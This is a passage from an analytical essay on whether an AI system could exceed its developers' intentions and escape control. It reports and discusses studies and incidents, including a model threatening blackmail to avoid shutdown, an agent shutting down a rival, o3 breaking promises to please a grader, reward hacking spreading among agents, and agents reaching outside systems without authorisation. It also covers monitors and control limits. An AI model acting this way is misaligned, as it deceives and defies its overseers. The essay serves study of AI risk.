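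Anthropic may have aimed at this ability, although it sounds like one that nobody aimed at. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that the improvement extends even to robotics tasks on which the model "has never explicitly been trained", so the model may have been trained on other robotics tasks. Anthropic also presents the result as a continuation of its models' growing usefulness in the physical world, so it may well have been hoping for it. Hoping for an ability is different from aiming at it, but outsiders can't tell from an announcement which the company was doing.

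OpenAI's results in mathematics raise the same difficulty, because they exceeded what the company expected by a wide margin but may have exceeded its aims by much less. Pachocki describes it as "deeply surreal" to see one solution after another appear in a single message thread, and he was evidently surprised. But OpenAI had been evaluating its models on open problems for more than a year, so proofs were hardly outside its plans.

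### The predictions that would measure overshoot

A company could measure overshoot directly by recording, before it trains a model, the score that would fully satisfy it on each ability and the range of scores it expects. After training, the overshoot is the actual score minus the satisfactory score. Separately, how far the actual score falls outside the expected range shows how badly the company misjudged its own method.

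For example, a laboratory might be satisfied with a score of 30% on a test of writing exploits and expect a score between 25% and 45%. If the model scores 70%, it overshoots the satisfactory score by 40 percentage points, and the laboratory has made a bad forecast. If the laboratory had expected 70%, the overshoot would be the same size, but the laboratory would have had time to prepare. For an ability that nobody is trying to improve, the previous model's score could serve as the satisfactory score.

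The company would have to record and date these numbers before training starts. Anscombe doubted that people can settle their intentions just by announcing them, and her doubt has some force here. A company embarrassed by a dangerous ability has a reason to say afterwards that it never wanted it, while one with shares to sell has a reason to say that it planned everything. Ranges would also let outsiders check the forecasts as a group. About one result in 20 should fall above the top of a company's 90% ranges, so if one in four does, the company habitually underestimates what it is building.

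A list made in advance can't include abilities nobody has thought of. Testers could partly make up for this by adding new tests after training and giving them to older models too. If the new model does far better than the older ones on a test the company never considered, that is evidence of overshoot. This method would still miss any ability that nobody thinks to test.

Anthropic already has part of such a record in its forecasts of how its future models would score and the results of its internal models. METR's staff saw both during their investigation at the company, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report. Comparing the two would show how often Anthropic's models surprise it, but not what it was aiming at. The public can't make that comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic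 in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterward, and that this might happen again. The filing concerns the pace of progress across a series of models, not the abilities of any one model, but it shows that even a company with all the internal data can be late to notice how fast its systems are improving.

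### How large a leap premise 3 needs

The 2026 leads over the trend are months long. Premise 3 requires a single build to cover the whole remaining distance to superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that distance is. The table compares several possible distances with Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in writing exploits.

| Time to superintelligence at the current pace | Size of the leap compared with Mythos Preview's |
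|---|---|
| 10 years | 17 times |
| 5 years | 9 times |
| 2 years | 3.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.7 times |

If superintelligence is still five or ten years away, no recorded case comes close to what premise 3 requires. Even three years of progress would be 42 points on the index, while Fable 5.2 beat the trend by six. If every five points doubles the odds of success, 42 points would multiply them by more than 300.

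If superintelligence is one year of ordinary progress away, a 12-month leap would reach it, and a leap of that size is inside the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview. A company that expected an ordinary next model, but got the one it had planned to build a year later, would then have built superintelligence. Premise 3 therefore becomes easier to satisfy as ordinary progress brings models closer to superintelligence, even if leaps don't get larger.

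Such a leap would also have to be broad, because superintelligence covers virtually every intellectual field. Mythos Preview's seven-month gain was in one specialised skill, and the evidence doesn't show a comparable gain even in finding the flaws that the skill depends on. The broadest measure available put Fable 5.2 five months ahead of its trend, but that measure is also built from benchmarks, which favour work that is easy to score.

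## Whether an unintended advance would run away

Premise 4 of the single-system argument is that a system far beyond its design would bring about a singularity before its developers could limit it. Great ability alone would not do this. If a model could answer any question in physics but did nothing between questions, it would change the world only as fast as people used it, and its owners could switch it off. A runaway AI is one whose growth in ability or influence continues against its developers' wishes and which they cannot stop. To become one, a surprisingly able system would also need:

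- an aim that persists from one task to the next and conflicts with what its developers want
- access to resources, such as computers, money or people who will act for it
- enough speed to act before people can respond
- developers who fail to notice what it is doing, or who notice and cannot stop it

If an AI exceeded its designers' intentions by enough, its extra ability alone might let it get resources, act quickly and avoid detection. It is much less obvious that extra ability would also give it a persistent aim, so most of the dispute about runaway AI is about aims.

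### Whether most goals favour gaining power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a robot built only to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these tendencies, because staying switched on and having more computers both help the robot play chess. Omohundro calls such a tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

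Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources, are useful for nearly all final goals. If both are true, an AI that became more capable than its developers intended could be dangerous even if they had given it a harmless goal.

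The strength of the argument depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose a system counts only the completion of its task as success. It would succeed 90% of the time if left running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, so trying to do so is worthwhile if the risk of getting caught, and any other drawback, reduces the chance of success by less than nine percentage points. If the task takes ten seconds and the chance of a shutdown in that time is one in a million, disabling the switch gains less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and almost any effort spent on it is wasted. The calculation also changes if the system's aims include leaving the switch alone.

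The psychologist Steven Pinker answers in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is different from wanting something. He thinks people who fear a power-hungry AI are projecting onto machines the motives that evolution gave humans. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire for power, but Omohundro doesn't claim that. His robot seeks power only because power helps it play chess. Pinker also finds it implausible that an AI could be smart enough to take over the world but foolish enough to wreck it by misunderstanding an instruction. Bostrom can reply that the AI might understand the instruction but have a different goal.

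In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, accepts that minds with very strange goals are possible but objects that Bostrom moves too easily from what is possible to what is likely. He argues that people will not pick a mind at random from all possible minds. He also doubts that real minds pursue one fixed goal, since their goals change as they learn and deal with others.

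Today's models partly support Goertzel's view. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human writing gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. But a model may not act on the values it understands, and later rounds of training reward high scores, which can steer it away from those values.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar concedes to Bostrom that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence friendly to people. But he places this among the unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve. His optimism is more persuasive if superintelligence arrives when expected than if an AI exceeds what its designers intended, because that may happen before the problem is solved.

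### An experiment on whose wishes a model follows

Developers rarely see directly what a trained model is aiming at. During reinforcement learning, when a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, a model that aims to do what its developers want and a model that aims for high scores behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

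1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
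3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far each copy's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though a model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

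They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So training had made the model more responsive to the grader's wishes only, not to everybody's.

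The same researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
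| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern. In one published example, the late version of the model recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would mark an unfinished task as failed, and broke its promise. The model had correctly identified what the leadership was supposed to want, which counts against Pinker's suggestion that a clever machine would go wrong only through a foolish misunderstanding.

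The increase was smaller on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the evidence for it there was mixed. The versions were experimental, and safety training might have changed their behaviour. The researchers doubt that ordinary safety training would be enough, because a model that seeks high scores can also get them by seeming safe.

Seeking a high score on the current task is also very different from the chess robot's behaviour. The late version of o3 was mostly honest after learning that honesty scored well, so its aim, whatever it was, did not require it to deceive people. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might value the score for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, and their method cannot distinguish between the two. They warn that in the extreme case a model might try to seize control of the scoring process. That would fit Omohundro's argument, but breaking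 a promise in order to finish a coding exercise is much weaker evidence of danger.

### Whether the aims persist

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes the "hot mess" paper by some researchers at Anthropic, which measured whether a model that fails a problem fails in the same way each time. The failures varied more on harder tasks. The researchers predicted that AI would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

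If they are right, a runaway is less likely, since taking control from people would be a very hard task. But as Kinne objects, the method needs a known correct answer for each problem, and most of the situations that matter don't have one. Inconsistent answers also don't show that a system has inconsistent aims, since a person who gives a different excuse every day can be consistently trying to avoid work.

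Experiments that test directly for self-preservation have a different weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options until it happened. The experiment shows that a model can resist shutdown under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how often one would.

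*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds newer cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The models' apparent aims differed across these failures. Coaching a whistleblower, for instance, looks more like a moral judgement that nobody asked for than an attempt to gain power.

A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to what Omohundro predicted. The experimenters put several Claude agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) in one workspace, where they competed for resources and good evaluations. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. This doesn't require a wish for dominance, because removing a competitor helps with almost any goal in a competition. The setting was artificial and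 meant to bring out bad behaviour, but the results of its tests led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies run thousands of copies of a model at once, so an unwanted behavior in one copy matters much more if it spreads to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this kind of spread occurs, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their programs to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

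Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
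|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

With no cheats in view, Luna's cheating rate was 44%, far above the 7% for agents working alone. This is probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents did. As in the o3 experiment, the models' behaviour depended heavily on what they had learned about scoring.

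Cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single cheater and labelled nothing as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents limited it to 12%.

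But the habit did not last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating seems to have depended on the shared record and the conversation, so a runaway would need a more durable way to sustain an aim, such as a permanent shared memory or further training on the agents' own work. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat could cause lasting harm in those ways.

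The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread this way among capable AIs, though every task in the study was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations gained unauthorised access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how they were being graded. Anthropic reported similar incidents involving its own models that month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames weak operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

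People disagree about what the incidents mean. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Volition may be the wrong thing to look for, because Omohundro's argument needs only behaviour that reliably pushes towards a goal. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the OpenAI incident, but that more capable agents will require better ones.

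Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, is more alarmed. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the OpenAI incident developed much as an attempted takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, because a runaway needs a persistent aim of that kind. The incidents are better evidence that agents can get resources nobody meant to give them, and that developers can be slow to stop them, than that an unintended advance would run away.

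### Limits on resources and speed

A runaway AI would need hardware to run on. The leading models require large numbers of specialised chips, most of them in data centres whose owners monitor their use. A system could try to rent or steal computing power, but large-scale use leaves bills and records. This limit is weakest if the advance comes from a much more efficient learning method, because copies of the system might then need little computing power to run as well.

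The need for physical experiments would slow a runaway AI, as it slows AI research, but influence over people does not always depend on new physical technology. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems might have over humanity. An AI with a bank account and an internet connection could also hire people to do physical work, as people already do. Slow experiments might therefore delay a runaway AI's technology for years without delaying its influence for nearly as long.

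Whether an unintended advance would run away depends partly on how fast it happens compared with how quickly people respond. Wiener warned that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, and such delays already happen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for unauthorised access to outside systems but missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The second search is reassuring about what had already happened, but a seven-month delay would be long enough for a system that needed only a few weeks to run away.

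Outside checks can also come at the wrong time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This pilot covered one month, ending on 16 March, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### Testing in stages

Most developers rely on catching problems in one model before they build a much more capable one. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso agrees, and thinks AI is much easier to make safe than people expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. He argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been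 extremely smooth. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Garriga-Alonso gives good reasons, but the last two mainly cast doubt on premise 3, that one build can make a very large leap. They give less reason to doubt premise 4, which concerns what would happen if such a leap occurred. Developers can learn from repeated small failures how to handle the next model only if it resembles the last. Yudkowsky still fears that there will not be enough time for such trial and error.

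Staged testing also requires tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. This behaviour looked right, but it did not show the developers what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking. A system far more capable than its developers expected would probably also be better at recognising tests, so tests could be least reliable for the systems where they matter most.

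### Drexler's case for separate services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether very capable AI needs to be one system with aims of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design bridges. Some would help develop new services, so AI research could become largely automatic without any one system rebuilding itself. Together the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence, but none would need a goal that outlasts its task.

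This arrangement offers some protection even against abilities that nobody foresaw. A translation service that turned out to be brilliant at military strategy would still receive only documents to translate, and would stop when it finished each translation. Because each task is short, it would also gain almost nothing from resisting shutdown.

Drexler shows that people could build AI this way, but not that they will. Customers want AI that completes long jobs without constant supervision, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that work for hours with access to email, files and payments. Such an agent is closer to Omohundro's chess robot than a translator is. Still, companies commonly run these agents in separate sessions that end when the job is done, which preserves part of Drexler's design.

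He also proposes that separate AI systems check one another's work. Vaid's reviewer, a copy of the same model as the agents it reviewed, rejected all but one of the cheats, so AI can be good at this. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents copied them, so separating services works only if developers also control what passes between them.

Even a perfect separation would not rule out a singularity. If thousands of companies used superhuman services to change the economy faster than anyone could follow, people might lose the power to predict and control events even though no machine was acting against their wishes. That would not make premise 4 true, because the developers could have limited their system but chose not to, perhaps for fear of losing to a competitor.

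### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, mainly because those models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

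The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They had less access than METR had for its later investigation of research speed. But they saw examples missing from the public report, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

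An overshoot would remove the main reason for METR's reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, a 1% chance that a model with such an aim could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model is unexpectedly powerful and the chance that it could cause a catastrophe rises to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, 50 times as high, even though the model is no more likely to have a dangerous aim. The safeguards would probably be more likely to fail too, because the developers designed them for a weaker model. If the low risk had come mainly from well-tested good aims, an unexpected gain in ability would matter much less.

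Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives much less protection if the developer and an outside assessor can disagree for months about whether a model has passed it.

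### What experts think about losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest official attempt to summarise expert opinion. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The report describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and which could be very costly to reverse (ASIS International). Published in February, before the summer's incidents, it judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to cause this, though they were improving in relevant ways. It found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also warned that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm (Inside Privacy).

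Survey estimates are older and depend heavily on wording. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen and cannot be more likely, so many respondents evidently did not have settled estimates.

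A smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests one reason for the disagreement. Of the 111 AI experts questioned, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Familiarity might make people worry, or worried people might read more about the subject, so the survey doesn't show who is right. But it does show that many experts dismiss the danger without having considered the main argument for it.

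Neither survey included a question on how likely it is that one system will far exceed its developers' aims and then escape their control. AI Impacts did ask about an argument for recursive self-improvement, which predicts a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Most respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question closest to an unintended advance was about AI systems in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely that those systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often surprise people. However, a system can do both without being more capable than its developers intended.

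The question about people's inability to control AI covers a runaway from a single build, an intelligence explosion and a gradual loss of influence, and the answers can't be divided among them. Christiano's much higher estimate has a similar limitation, because it mostly concerns the recursive route. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he expects the danger to come after AI has begun to automate AI research, and to involve very large numbers of agents.
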